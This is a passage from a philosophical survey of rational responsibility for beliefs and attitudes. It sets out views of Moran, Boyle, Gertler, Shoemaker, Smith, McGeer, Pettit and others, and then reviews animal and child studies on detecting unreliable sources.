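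Hieronymi also explains why people are tempted to think they are responsible only for what they choose. We can infer little about someone from her horribly messy kitchen unless she made the mess on purpose, foresaw it or could have cleaned it up. Choice matters here because it connects the mess to her attitudes. But her attitudes need no such connection to her, since they are what we judge when we call her inconsiderate.

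### Authority and control

Richard Moran draws a similar distinction. He uses "control" for managing an attitude from outside, and says that a person has "authority" over an attitude when it depends on her own view of the reasons for it. In an example from *Replies to Critics* (Moran 2007), someone wonders whether to tell a friend what a reader said about his manuscript, and concludes that on balance she doesn't want to. She does not then have to make herself not want to, because her conclusion is already what she wants. If she had been thinking about what somebody else should want, she would still have to persuade him.

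Moran thinks this is also why people can usually say what they believe without studying themselves. When someone is asked whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky, not at whether she has packed an umbrella. If she had to infer her belief from the umbrella, she might get it right, but she would be treating it as a fact about herself and not as her answer to a question about the weather. Moran is describing a standard that rational people are expected to meet, and he allows that people sometimes do have to infer their beliefs in this way.

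Gertler reports in *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate* that Matthew Boyle thinks believing is itself active, something a person goes on doing for as long as she holds the belief. He contrasts accountability for a belief with accountability for an explosion of munitions in one's basement. The basement's owner is accountable because she could have done something about the munitions, whereas a believer is accountable more directly, for taking the world to be a certain way now, given the reasons available to her.

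Boyle also treats a rational believer's awareness of her belief as part of the believing, though it need only be tacit. In "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016) he argues that the power of reason transforms the rest of the human mind, so that even a person's perceptions and desires differ in kind from a dog's. He therefore rejects the idea that a human mind is an animal mind with a power of reasoning added. Korsgaard's description of stepping back from an inclination to believe would then be misleading if it suggested that people share the inclination with dogs and only later review it. On this view, the adult who sees the informant point and walks straight to the left box has already taken the pointing as a reason.

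This would explain why people are responsible for beliefs they have never examined. But the awareness Boyle describes must be minimal if it accompanies every rational belief. Earlier we imagined an adult who sincerely denies trusting the informant but always goes where he points. Boyle could say she is aware of her trust but can't put it into words. However, the less this awareness enables her to do, the harder it is to see why it should make her responsible, or how we could tell that a dog lacks it.

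### Diane's struggle

Moran and Boyle both single out people whose attitudes respond directly to reasons, but Gertler thinks they exaggerate the importance of this directness. She already suggested this with her detached juror, who got rid of a stubborn belief by picturing the defendant asleep in bed, and she now develops the point with a longer example.

Diane finds the arguments against free will compelling and concludes that nobody is morally responsible for anything. She tries to persuade her friends that praise and blame are misguided. But when she sees an oil company executive leave his parked SUV, she thinks "he's got it coming!" and scratches it with her keys. Thinking over this and similar incidents, she realises that she has not taken her own conclusion to heart. She has good evidence that mindfulness meditation reduces the influence of passing thoughts and feelings, so she takes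 it up. Once she is an experienced meditator, she no longer blames anyone.

At first, Diane argued as if blame was never justified but reacted as if it often was. Gertler leaves open whether she then had two conflicting beliefs or none. By the end, what Diane says, feels and does all fit her judgement of the evidence. But she achieved this by meditating, which is not a way of weighing evidence, so by Moran's standard she has only controlled her attitude, not exercised authority over it.

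Gertler argues that Diane is nevertheless fully responsible for her new attitude, and that it is truly her own. Some philosophers tie responsibility to a person's values, and Diane made this effort because she values believing what the evidence supports. Others tie it to the ability to recognise and respond to reasons, which she has. Still others tie it to whether reactions such as admiration would be appropriate, and admiring her does seem appropriate. It matters that her reasons were the arguments about free will. If she had wanted to become a sceptic only because sceptics would be voting on her tenure, she would have had the wrong kind of reason for the belief.

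Tristram McPherson raised an objection using a character he calls Bad Diane, who has the same mixed attitude as Diane, sees just as clearly that it does not fit her evidence, and does nothing about it. McPherson suggests that the two women are equally good at judging evidence, and that Diane is merely better at acting on her judgement that she ought to change. Gertler replies that she is defending Diane's rationality as a whole, which includes her decisions about what to do. This is a fair answer to the charge that Diane was not being rational, but Diane's extra credit may still be for taking up meditation and keeping at it, rather than for the belief she ended up with.

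Gertler concedes that nobody could respond to reasons *only* by managing herself, and Moran and Boyle can build a reply on this. To have a reason to meditate, Diane first had to see that the arguments supported scepticism. If she had needed meditation to see that too, she would have needed to see some earlier reason for it, and so on without end. So her indirect way of responding to reasons depends on a direct one. Gertler thinks this shows only that direct responses are a necessary part of the process. But if people can manage their beliefs for good reasons only because they respond to some reasons directly, then direct responses are more than a quicker way to the same result.

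Diane's position also changes as she goes along. Moran sees nothing wrong with using outside help, and mentions people who need it to quit smoking. But he holds that a person waiting to see whether the help will work cannot speak for her own attitude with authority. Halfway through, Diane can say that blame is unjustified, but she can only predict whether she will blame the next executive she sees. By the end, meditation has removed an obstacle and the arguments move her directly, so she can say what she thinks about blame just by thinking about free will.

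We can test this reply by changing the ending of Diane's story. Suppose meditation left her so detached that she would never blame anyone again, even if she became convinced that people had free will. She would still be responsible for having meditated, but her failure to blame people would look more like numbness than a view she held for reasons. Gertler's Diane is different, because a good new argument would change her mind, either at once or after more work on herself. If at once, she has the kind of responsiveness that Moran and Boyle value. If every change of mind would take another course of meditation, she is a more serious problem for them, though also a much stranger person. Gertler is right that a belief is no less Diane's own because of how she came to have it, but it is much less clear whether she could be equally responsible for a belief that *never* responded directly to her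 reasons.

### Attitudes that nobody can justify

When Diane scratched the SUV, she felt an anger that she herself thought nothing could justify. David Shoemaker argues that people can be responsible for such attitudes without being answerable for them. In a 2011 article, he describes a mother who judges her serial killer son to be worthless but cannot stop caring about him, and a woman who still cares about a former partner who treated her horribly. He thinks these cares do not rest on reasons, so asking the women to justify them would be pointless. But the cares do reveal something important about who the women are.

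Shoemaker concludes that there are several kinds of responsibility. An attitude is *attributable* to someone if it expresses her deepest commitments, which is enough for us to call her generous or cowardly because of it. She is *answerable* for it only if it reflects her judgement about reasons. She is *accountable* if she is also liable to sanctions, such as open resentment, for violating the basic demands of a relationship. He illustrates the last distinction with a couple, George and Martha. Martha may just be disappointed if George ignores her hints every year and gives her carnations, which she dislikes, but she may attack him with a golf club if he has affairs.

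Smith thinks George is answerable in both cases and has simply done something worse in the second. She points out that Martha might one day lose her temper about the carnations. George would still be the same man giving the same present, so it would be odd if he had become responsible in a new way.

The mother's case is harder. Smith suspects that the mother does have reasons for caring, which come from the life she has shared with her son. A woman who had given the same baby up for adoption at birth would probably not feel this. But this shows only that the mother's care depends on their history, not that she treats the history as a reason. Someone might love a song only because it was playing during a happy summer, without thinking that this made it good. Smith admits that examples will not settle the matter.

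Smith has a better objection to the idea that attributability is a kind of responsibility. Obsessive-compulsive disorder can explain much of what a person does and feels, but we do not call someone a coward if the disorder makes her too afraid of contamination to leave the house. Smith thinks this is because we do not regard the person as answerable for her fear. Yet the fear seems to reflect a judgement that the world outside is dangerous, so Smith's own view might imply that the person is answerable for it. Smith accepts that this worry is serious and would answer it by showing that in such disorders the fear lacks the right connection to the person's judgement, but she does not work out what the right connection is.

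Shoemaker also gives an example unrelated to love or morality, in which a man fears spiders but sincerely says that they are not dangerous. We criticise him for being irrational, yet he has no reasons for being irrational, so it seems that he cannot be answerable for it. Smith replies that the man is answerable for the fear and for the belief, and that his irrationality is just his having both. Similarly, once we know that someone is responsible for his contempt for black people and for refusing to hire them, it makes little sense to ask whether he is also responsible for his racism.

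This works well enough if one of the two attitudes is mistaken, as the man's fear presumably is. It works less well for someone who intends to spend all of Saturday in Leeds and also all of it in Paris. Each plan might be excellent, and the only problem is that she has both. Smith would probably have to say that with each intention she answers a question about what to do on Saturday, and that neither answer can be good if she ignores the other.

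In *Answerability without Answers*, Hubbs (2013) defends Smith's side in another way, arguing that people can be answerable even when they have nothing to say for themselves. In an example he takes from Anscombe, a petty thief is asked why he stole something and says "I just felt like it." The thief does not justify the theft, but he accepts that the question applies to him. Someone who took another person's umbrella by mistake could reject the question, because she did not know it belonged to someone else.

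According to Hubbs, Shoemaker assumes that we ask for reasons only to find out what they are. We may also be asking a person to defend or disavow what she has done. She can usually disavow an intention by giving it up, and an action by stopping. The thief cannot undo his theft, but he can admit that it was unjustified. The mother can likewise admit that her care for her son is unjustified. If she says "I know I shouldn't, but I still do," she has understood the question and answered it honestly.

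One might object that the thief could have left the thing alone if he had thought about it, whereas the mother cannot stop caring by thinking. Hubbs answers that this begs the question, because Scanlon and Smith deny that responsibility depends on voluntary control. They do deny it, but Hieronymi replaces voluntary control with evaluative control, and the mother seems to lack that too, since her view of her son has changed and her care has not. Hubbs has shown that we can sensibly ask her about her care, but not that she is responsible for it in quite the way she would be for a belief she could drop on seeing that it was baseless.

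### Why not the dog?

A dog that believes there is food in the left box has also settled the question of where the food is. It heads for that box, but may change course if it smells food in the other one. If people are responsible for their beliefs because beliefs settle questions, it is unclear why the dog is not responsible for this one. Anyone who grounds responsibility in the attitude itself must either accept that the dog is responsible or find some difference between the dog and an adult human.

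For Hieronymi, the difference is that a creature must be able to think about reasons before anyone can ask for its reasons. This is plausible, but it does not follow from what she says about settling questions. She insists that to settle a question is simply to have the belief, and by that standard the dog has settled one. Anyone who asks "Why?" must therefore also assume that the person asked can consider what supports her answer. This assumption excludes the dog, so her account depends at least as much on the ability to think about reasons as on the settling of questions.

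Scanlon requires the same kind of ability, since he thinks that only creatures that can recognise and assess reasons have judgement-sensitive attitudes. When the dog smells food in the other box, its belief changes, but not because it has judged that the evidence has changed. Hieronymi counts Scanlon among the philosophers who appeal to reflection, but people can assess reasons without assessing themselves. The husband in Peacocke's example assessed the evidence of the missing car without thinking about his own belief. If that is enough for judgement-sensitivity, Scanlon can exclude the dog without requiring reflective self-assessment.

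Smith has a harder time excluding the dog, because she counts so much as a judgement. If a person can treat someone's race as a reason for distrust without being aware of it, a dog that growls at the postman might treat his uniform as a reason for alarm. Smith could reply that it makes no sense to demand that a dog justify its growling. That is surely right, but we still need to explain why it makes no sense.

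Hubbs begins with a puppy that has destroyed a couch. We might scold it or train it, he says, but we would not ask it to justify itself, because a dog cannot justify what it does. Yet the killer's mother cannot justify her care either, and he says that she is answerable. So the puppy cannot be exempt just because it has no justification to give. Unlike the puppy, the mother can recognise that the question applies to her and admit that her care is unjustified.

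This is a good way of telling them apart, but it is awkward for anyone who hoped to do without reflection. Someone who admits that her care is unjustified is thereby judging that one of her own attitudes is poorly supported. So Hubbs makes answerability depend on reflective self-assessment for attitudes that will not change, though he does not need it for those that do. Someone who stops believing the informant when she hears about his record has disavowed her belief in the ordinary way, and she may have thought only about him.

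Boyle can deny that the dog and the adult settle the question in the same sense. If reason transforms the whole mind, the adult's belief is a different kind of state from the dog's, so they share no state that would make both of them responsible. Of these answers, only this one places the difference in the belief itself. But it makes self-awareness part of rational belief, so Boyle agrees with defenders of the reflective view that responsible believers are aware of their own minds. He disagrees about whether they need a further ability to inspect what they find there. He also needs to explain how children get from one kind of belief to the other, since a child's belief about a box doesn't obviously change when she becomes able to defend it.

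These answers differ widely on the four-year-old who says "because he pointed." On Scanlon's account, she is responsible for her belief if she can see that the informant's mistakes count against trusting him. Hubbs would also require that, if she sees this but cannot give up the belief, she be able to admit that she shouldn't have it, which is demanding for a four-year-old. For Boyle, it depends on whether she already believes things in the self-aware way that adults do, and we cannot tell that from her answer about the pointing.

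## Does rational responsibility depend on being able to answer to other people?

A child who says "because he pointed" is usually replying to somebody. Adults ask children for their reasons long before the children can give good ones, and several philosophers think this is how people become able to answer for their beliefs. This view might also solve Boyle's problem of how a child's beliefs come to be like an adult's.

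Responsibility could depend on other people in two ways. We might need them to acquire or keep the abilities that make us responsible, as most of us need a teacher to learn to read, though we can then read alone. Or responsibility might consist in a relation to other people, as debt consists in owing something to somebody. A defender of the reflective view can accept the first possibility, since other people might teach us to assess ourselves. If the second is correct, the reflective view has left something out.

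### Minds that correct themselves

Anything with a mind must represent its surroundings and, at least in favourable conditions, pursue its goals in ways that are right given those representations. *The self-regulating mind* (McGeer and Pettit 2002) distinguishes two ways of meeting these constraints. A system may meet them just because its parts work that way, or it may also be able to recognise them *as* constraints and regulate itself to meet them more often. McGeer and Pettit think human minds have this further ability.

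A dog that smells food in the other box can change course without any idea that beliefs ought to fit the evidence. The adult has that idea and knows that she might misjudge the informant's record. She can guard against this, for example by writing down his successes and failures or waiting until she is less hungry.

These steps don't guarantee that she will get it right. She still relies on processes she doesn't supervise when she looks at the list and sees that ten successes in twenty is no better than chance. Self-regulation makes those processes more likely to work well. It avoids Kornblith's regress because it doesn't require a second mind to check the first.

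McGeer and Pettit think that language makes self-regulation possible. To ask whether one claim supports another, a thinker must be able to attend to the claims themselves, and sentences let her do so. Once the adult has said "The food is on the left" and "He's no better than a coin toss", she and anyone who hears her can ask whether the two fit together. A self-regulating adult may think only about boxes and informants, as the husband in Peacocke's example thought only about the car and its brakes, whereas in private introspection a person looks inward for a state that only she can observe.

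So far, this requires language but not conversation. Pettit (2025) argues in *When minds converse* that conversation itself gave rise to the abilities that make human minds special. O'Madagain (2026) explains the argument in *Philip Pettit's When Minds Converse* with two hunters who disagree about whether the deer are in the valley or on the mountain. They can't hunt together until they agree, so each has to find evidence and put it into words. People who expect such disputes have a reason to look for evidence before they speak, and eventually before they make up their minds.

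Pettit's account explains why people who talk to each other would need to check their evidence, not how their brains came to be able to do it. O'Madagain thinks this limit protects Pettit from Jerry Fodor's familiar objection that nobody can learn a word without already being able to think about what it stands for. But it also means something other than conversation might have created the same need.

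### Being held to one's word

When a woman says that she is angry or would like some plum pudding, we usually take her word for it. McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, denies that this is because she can observe her own mind better than we can, using a thought experiment from Moran. In it, a woman perceives all her own thoughts and feelings without error but has no influence over any of them. Something is badly wrong with her because she knows her mind only as a telepath might know it, though nothing need be wrong with the telepath.

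McGeer concludes that our authority comes from our ability to make what we say about ourselves true. Suppose Ruth tells her colleagues that she trusts Daniel. They will expect her to let him count the cash, and if they discover that she secretly recounts it, they will want to know why. She can explain herself, apologise, take back what she said or start treating him differently. Each of these helps make her words and actions consistent again. McGeer thinks we learn to hold ourselves to what we say about ourselves because other people hold us to it.

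Moran also thinks people have a say in what their attitudes are, but he emphasises deliberation. McGeer thinks his ideal doesn't suit creatures who, like us, have had to grow into rational agency. On her account, it matters less whether Ruth's suspicion vanishes as soon as she judges it baseless. If it lingers, having lunch with Daniel may be a good way of living up to what she has said.

McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, compares this to chess. A beginner can easily memorise the rules, but she needs practice and a lot of correction to play well. Two good players can read each other's intentions from the board because they have learned to think in the same way. If one makes a move that seems to make no sense, the other assumes that one of them has made a mistake, rather than looking for private rules that would explain the move, and they work out which of them is wrong. McGeer thinks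 people similarly learn shared norms about what to believe on given evidence, what to want, and what to do in light of both. Even experts continue to rely on other people's corrections.

One objection is that children have to learn chess but are rational by nature. No one has to teach a toddler to look for her ball where she saw it roll. McGeer accepts that any creature that copes flexibly with its surroundings must roughly conform to the basic norms of rationality. A squirrel needs no training in these norms to escape a barking dog by running up a tree. So if McGeer is right, a creature's beliefs can be open to rational assessment without social practice. But social practice might still explain why people are responsible for their beliefs, because a squirrel can be wrong that a dog is dangerous but can't take correction from other squirrels.

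Being held to one's word is only part of this. A man who says the food is on the left, bets on it and opens the left box acts consistently with what he said, but his belief is no better supported than before. To be responsible for the belief, he must also be open to questions about his evidence. McGeer can say this because her norms include norms of evidence, but those norms are not about keeping one's word.

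### Does holding people responsible make them responsible?

In "The Hard Problem of Responsibility" (2015), McGeer and Pettit ask what we mean when we tell someone who has ignored a good reason that she could have responded to it. Suppose Ruth usually recognises bad evidence, but didn't notice that she was relying on Daniel's accent. If something prevented her from noticing, it seems that she couldn't have noticed at the time. If nothing did, her failure looks like a fluke, and it is hard to see why she should be criticised for it.

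They answer, roughly, that people's ability to respond to reasons depends partly on their sensitivity to what others expect of them. Ruth is more careful about evidence because she lives among people who might ask her for it. When a colleague tells her "You could have noticed that", he is treating her as someone who can respond to such expectations and helping her to remain so.

McGeer and Pettit can say without circularity that holding Ruth responsible supports the ability that makes it fitting to hold her responsible. Criticism can maintain an ability, and the ability can make the next criticism fair, just as a path makes a moor easy to cross and people maintain the path by crossing. The account would be circular if they had to say that Ruth is responsible simply because people treat her as responsible, since nobody could then treat her that way by mistake.

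It is harder to explain how the process starts. A two-year-old may not yet have any ability that criticism could sustain. McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, calls her account of reactions such as blame and gratitude "proleptic", meaning that these reactions anticipate a capacity they help to develop. Parents often do this when they ask a small child "Why did you do that?" without expecting much of an answer. The question does the child no harm, though blaming her as one might blame an adult would be unfair. But if the question is fair only as a way of teaching her, she is not yet rationally responsible. She becomes responsible later, when she can use the criticism her parents have been offering.

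Timing is also a problem for the account of Ruth. Criticising her today might make her more careful tomorrow, but this doesn't show that she could have been more careful last week. McGeer and Pettit can answer that she was already sensitive to other people's expectations last week, so a single question from a colleague might have been enough to make her notice her mistake. This answer gives "You could have noticed" a clear meaning, but since nobody asked her, it is less clear whether the criticism is fair.

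Scolding can sustain a puppy's good behaviour too, so a reaction's having this effect isn't enough to make its target responsible. Ruth must also be able to recognise the criticism as a reason, which the puppy can't do. So on McGeer and Pettit's view, responsibility still requires a grasp of reasons, which other people help us develop and keep.

This also applies to people whom others wrongly refuse to take seriously. If the staff of a nursing home agree with whatever an old woman says, she might after some years become careless about what she believes, and the staff would be partly to blame. But as long as she would give a serious question some thought, she is responsible for her beliefs, even though nobody treats her as responsible.

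### Accountability by default

The epistemologist Michael Williams connects knowledge to other people more strongly. He thinks that to be an epistemic subject, someone who can know things or fail to know them, is to be accountable for what one believes. He gives reflection only a limited role. In *Problems of Knowledge* (2001), he rejects the idea that a responsible person must have grounds ready for each belief before she holds it. Like Brandom, he thinks people are entitled to many beliefs by default. He adds that anyone who challenges such a belief needs a reason to do so.

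Suppose a woman has read a timetable and believes that the last train leaves at ten past six. If a friend asks how she knows it isn't a misprint, she can reasonably ignore him unless he has some reason to suspect one. But if he says "That's last winter's timetable", she must look for a newer one, explain why the old one is still good, or stop relying on it. Until he spoke, she could have been a responsible believer without thinking about her evidence.

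Most challenges like this are about the world. But her friend might instead say "You haven't got your glasses on", and to answer him she would have to think about how far she can trust her eyes. So accountability does require some ability to think about oneself. A defender of the reflective view, who requires only the *capacity* for self-assessment, could accept almost all of this. The remaining disagreement is about whether that capacity is what makes her responsible, or just one of several capacities she needs to meet challenges.

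The larger difficulty is saying what makes a challenge legitimate. In a town where everyone thought foreigners were thieves, nobody would have challenged Ruth's suspicion of Daniel. If default entitlement depended on what other people were actually willing to question, she would be entitled to the suspicion, which seems plainly wrong. *Reflective Naturalism* raises a similar worry about the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who sometimes puts scare quotes around "good" when writing about good reasons. The worry is that if reasons are good only because a group treats them as good, it is hard to see why they are reasons to believe anything.

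Williams can avoid this problem by saying that a belief loses its default standing whenever there is a good ground for challenging it, whether or not anybody is willing to do so. This is surely the better view, but it means that the standard for Ruth's belief, and for her answers to other people's questions about it, comes from the evidence and not from her neighbours.

### Conversation among people who know themselves poorly

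The experiments in which people misjudged their reasons led Doris to deny that responsibility depends on accurate reflection. His *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (2018) explains why he takes scepticism about responsibility seriously even though nobody knows how often people make such mistakes. Blaming a person is morally serious, so a realistic chance that we are wronging her is reason enough to worry.

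He answers the sceptic with what he calls a dialogic theory, on which people can realise their values by talking with each other, even if they know themselves poorly. Suppose a man tells his friends that he left banking to spend more time with his children, when really he was bored. His friends believe him. They ask how the children are, and tease him when he takes on weekend work. After a few years he has organised his whole life around his children. His explanation for leaving was false, but it expressed something he valued, and his friends' reactions helped him to live by it.

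This example is about how a man lives, and whether he is responsible for his beliefs is a separate question. The former banker's belief that he had left for his children's sake was mistaken, however good a father he later became. Somebody who remembered his complaints about boredom could fairly have asked him what he based that belief on. So the theory better explains how people can be responsible for their actions without accurate self-knowledge than how they can be responsible for their beliefs about themselves.

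Conversation can improve people's reasoning. In "Collaborative Reasoning" (1998), the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students Wason's card problem. Only 9 per cent of those who worked alone chose the right cards, but 75 per cent of groups of five or six did. If groups had succeeded only when at least one member would have solved the problem alone, we would expect about 40 per cent of them to succeed. The discussion itself must have helped, presumably because the students could see what was wrong with each other's answers.

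But the card problem has a right answer that people tend to accept once someone explains it. Conversation is less reliable on other subjects. Ruth got rid of her suspicion only by avoiding a colleague who gossips about Daniel. Doris's theory therefore can't count every conversation as an exercise of agency. It has to distinguish talk that helps people live by their values from talk that merely influences them. A natural suggestion is that people must be able to consider what others say and reject it if it is unconvincing, but anyone who can do that already has a modest ability to assess reasons.

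### A reasoner who has never had company

A castaway who grew up among other people poses little problem for social accounts. Geurts (2017), in *Making Sense of Self Talk*, argues that people talk to themselves using linguistic devices that were originally for talking to others. *Reflective Naturalism* similarly treats private reasoning as derived from argument between people, but still as indispensable. In Descartes's *Meditations*, a solitary thinker improves his arguments by anticipating where a reader would object. A castaway could do the same. McGeer's view suggests that he might get worse at it over the years without anyone to correct him, but he wouldn't stop being responsible as soon as he was stranded.

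A person who has never met anyone else is a harder test. In Ibn Tufayl's *Hayy ibn Yaqzan*, a twelfth-century philosophical tale, a doe raises a boy on an island with no other people. When she dies, he examines her eyes and ears and finds nothing wrong with them. He decides that the fault must lie in an organ inside her chest, and cuts her open to look for it. Many years later, a visitor called Absal arrives and teaches him to speak.

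If Absal then asks why he looked in the doe's chest, Hayy can explain how he ruled out the eyes and ears. Absal could also criticise him if he had overlooked an obvious wound. Learning to speak seems to have let Hayy report reasons he already had. Someone who thinks that accountability requires other people might still say that he became responsible only when he learned to speak. But if he already understood how the evidence bore on his conclusion, it is odd to say that Absal's arrival made him responsible for it. He was already able to take criticism, though he had no language and nobody to criticise him.

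Ibn Tufayl's story is fiction, and a real child who grew up alone would almost certainly not reason like Hayy. The story counts against the claim that responsibility is like debt, but not against the claim that human beings need other people to learn to reason well.

### Reasoning without language

Illness or injury can also take language away from somebody who already reasons well. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) studied a man with severe aphasia who could no longer reliably understand or produce sentences. He still did well on tests of causal reasoning and of understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Someone like him might not be able to tell us why he trusted the informant, but if we showed him the record, he might shake his head and go to neither box. We would be wrong to treat him like the dog just because he couldn't explain himself.

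He had used language for decades before he lost it, so his case shows that reasoning can survive the loss of language, but not that it can develop without it. A study from Nicaragua, where deaf people began creating a new sign language in the late 1970s, suggests that language helps people to think about beliefs in particular. In "Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding" (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested signers of different ages. The older signers, though adults, had few signs for thinking and knowing, and most did badly on a picture test about what a person with a false belief would do. The younger signers had more of these signs and did better. About two years later, the older signers had learned more of them, and their understanding of false belief had improved.

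Few people would deny that the older signers had been responsible for their beliefs all along. They could presumably point out to a friend that a shop was shut or that a bus had already gone, and accept the same kind of correction in return. But they had trouble thinking about beliefs. If responsibility required thinking about one's own beliefs as beliefs, they might not have counted as responsible, which is a good reason to think it requires less.

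Animals might check their evidence without language. O'Madagain describes experiments in which he and his colleagues gave children and great apes conflicting clues about where a reward was. When both clues came from their own observation, apes were more likely to look again before choosing than three-year-olds, who tended to follow the latest clue. But when a partner who had seen a different clue chose the other place, children became more likely to check again, whereas apes largely ignored the partner's choice. O'Madagain concludes that there may be a non-social route to assessing evidence as well as a social one.

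If so, conversation isn't necessary for every kind of checking, and Pettit's account describes only how humans came to do it. But the results also suggest that social accounts are partly right. The apes may have been better than the youngest children at noticing a problem with their own evidence, but they hardly seemed to treat another animal's disagreement as a reason to look again. A creature like that could think carefully without our being able to reason with it. Defenders of the reflective view must either say that such a creature is responsible if it is careful enough, or accept that self-assessment makes someone responsible only if other people's objections can influence it.

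### Fluent excuses

Martin runs a small firm and has a good explanation for each person he hires. He chose one woman for her experience, an inexperienced man for his enthusiasm, and another man for his degree. He sincerely believes these explanations, but everyone he hires went to his old school. Whenever experience would have favoured a candidate from another school, he has concluded that enthusiasm mattered more.

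Judged by any one of his explanations, Martin would seem fully accountable, since he understands the question and gives a relevant answer. The problem appears only when someone compares what he says about one applicant with what he does about the next. McGeer's account handles this well, because she thinks a person's authority over his own mind depends on bringing his deeds into line with his words. Her account also suggests a remedy, since his colleagues could make him write down what he is looking for before he reads any applications, and hold him to it. If he then hires the most experienced applicant, who went to a different school, he has begun to act on his stated reasons.

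If this works, it was fair all along to ask him for his reasons, even though the ones he gave were not influencing his choices. But suppose nothing works, and he keeps accepting each criticism, sincerely promising to do better, and then hiring another old schoolmate with a new explanation. Eventually it would make little sense to go on arguing with him about whom to hire, because he would be commenting on choices that neither he nor anyone else could influence by giving reasons.

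He might still be responsible for some of what he says. If he calls an applicant experienced and a colleague shows him that she has never had a job, he can withdraw the claim. He is answerable for that belief because the correction changes it, but not for a preference that no criticism can change. A hypocrite who talks about merit but knowingly hires his friends is different, because he could act on the reasons he gives and has decided not to.

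## Do animals and young children assess their own reasons?

Martin can state reasons, but they have no effect on whom he hires. An animal, by contrast, might be able to change its mind for a reason but unable to state one. Researchers have recently begun to test whether any animal also judges how good its reasons are, which is partly an empirical question. Most of their experiments involve a hidden reward and a misleading clue, much like the informant case.

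The results could challenge both the sufficiency claim and the necessity claim of the reflective view. A chimpanzee that assesses its reasons but is not responsible for its beliefs would count against the sufficiency claim. A four-year-old who can be argued out of a mistake but cannot assess her reasons would count against the necessity claim.

### What it takes to distrust a source

Melis and Monsó accept that animals often respond to evidence without reflecting on it. They imagine a thirsty gazelle that reaches a waterhole, sees no predators and believes it is safe to drink. When something rustles in the bushes, the gazelle believes the opposite and runs. The rustle is an *overriding defeater*, a reason to replace a belief with its negation, and the gazelle only has to notice the rustle to revise its belief.

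Responding to an undermining defeater requires more of an animal. Suppose the gazelle has fled, and then notices that the wind is shaking every bush in sight. This shows that the rustling was poor evidence of a lion, though not that there is no lion. Melis and Monsó argue that to respond to such a defeater, an animal must identify something as evidence and judge it likely to mislead. Korsgaard treats identifying and assessing evidence as the core of reflection. So an animal that responded to undermining defeaters would have a basic form of reflection, with or without language.

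It is basic because it need not involve thoughts about thoughts. The thought "He is unreliable", for example, is about an informant, not about anyone's beliefs. The husband in Peacocke's example responded to an undermining defeater without thinking about his own belief. An animal could therefore meet all of Melis and Monsó's requirements and still lack reflective self-assessment, because it might never judge its own beliefs or reasoning.

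An animal may stop following a misleading source because of repeated disappointment, without judging the source at all. Melis and Monsó therefore suggest a stricter test, in which the source that misled the animal offers a new kind of clue in a new setting. If the animal distrusts that source the first time this happens, while still trusting a source that has been reliable, it has probably recognised the first source as unreliable.

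When they wrote, nobody had published a test designed for this purpose, so they drew on studies with other aims. In "Do Dogs Follow Behavioral Cues from an Unreliable Human?" (2015), Takaoka and colleagues had a person point to one of two containers. At first, the pointing reliably led dogs to food. In the second phase, it sometimes led them to an empty container. In the third phase, the person was reliable again, but the dogs tended not to follow. To check whether the dogs had just grown tired of the game, a second experiment had a new person do the pointing in the third phase, and the dogs tended to follow the newcomer. This fits the idea that the dogs had learned to distrust the first person in particular.

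Chimpanzees faced a harder problem in "Smoke and Mirrors" (2016), by Krachun and colleagues. They saw a large grape go into one box and a small grape into another, but lenses on the boxes made the large grape look small and the small grape look large. Every chimpanzee came to choose the small-looking grape. Melis and Monsó think the best explanation is that the chimpanzees knew the grape only *seemed* small, and so judged what they saw to be misleading. Only some of the chimpanzees passed two similar tests, one with a mirror that seemed to add grapes to a group and one with filters that disguised a box's colour.

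An older study of wild vervet monkeys, by Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth (1988), comes closest to a change of setting. They repeatedly played a recording of one monkey's "wrr", a call that warns of another group nearby, when none was there. The listeners soon took little notice of it, and they also took less notice of that monkey's "chutter", which signals an aggressive encounter with another group. But they didn't completely ignore the chutter the first time they heard it, and the two calls have similar meanings.

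### Learning from disappointment

Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, sympathise with this project but think even the most promising of these studies cannot support it. In the second phase of the dog study, the dogs repeatedly followed the pointing and found nothing. Each empty container was an overriding defeater, and it could also have weakened the dogs' association between that person's pointing and food (extinction). The dogs had no such history with the newcomer, and dogs generally follow pointing. So we can explain both experiments without supposing that the dogs judged anyone's reliability.

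The chimpanzees may also have learned from a few disappointments to avoid the bigger-looking grape when the grapes are in the boxes. Melis and Monsó had argued against a similar explanation, because chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn to pick the smaller of two rewards to get the larger. Niederl and Virányi call the rule they propose simple to learn, but they don't explain why chimpanzees would learn it so much faster. The objection therefore seems weaker against the lens study than against the dog study.

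They call the general difficulty the *Acquisition Problem*. If an animal can learn that a source is unreliable only by being let down by it, whatever the animal does next might come directly from those experiences. Niederl and Virányi hold that we shouldn't accept one explanation of an animal's behaviour over another unless the evidence favours it, whichever is simpler, so they don't claim that the simpler explanation is true. If we could only watch an adult who had followed the informant's pointing to several empty boxes and now went to neither, we would be equally unsure about her, but we can also ask her.

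Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, tried to avoid the difficulty by changing the clue, as Melis and Monsó had suggested. They tested 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. A reward lay behind one of two screens. One informant always indicated the right screen, and the other was right only half the time, like the informant who points at the boxes. Each informant indicated a screen first by crouching behind it, later by lifting a container above it, and finally by making a sound there. A subject who had learned from the crouching that an informant was unreliable should have been wary when that informant first lifted a container.

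None of the three groups followed the reliable informant more than the unreliable one. In later tasks that set the two against each other, subjects chose the reliable informant almost exactly half the time. The children and dogs followed both informants less as the experiment went on, and the pigs showed a similar trend. The subjects may have concluded that the informants were unreliable as a pair, or just become less sure what to do. Blakey and colleagues don't decide between these explanations, and they point out that subjects had only eight misleading trials to learn from. They suggest giving the task to adults, who certainly can respond to undermining defeaters. If adults failed too, the task would be a more likely explanation for the results than an inability in two-year-olds.

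Blakey and colleagues admit that even a success would have been ambiguous. The reliable informant led subjects to more rewards, and that alone might have made them prefer that person.

### The stone in the box

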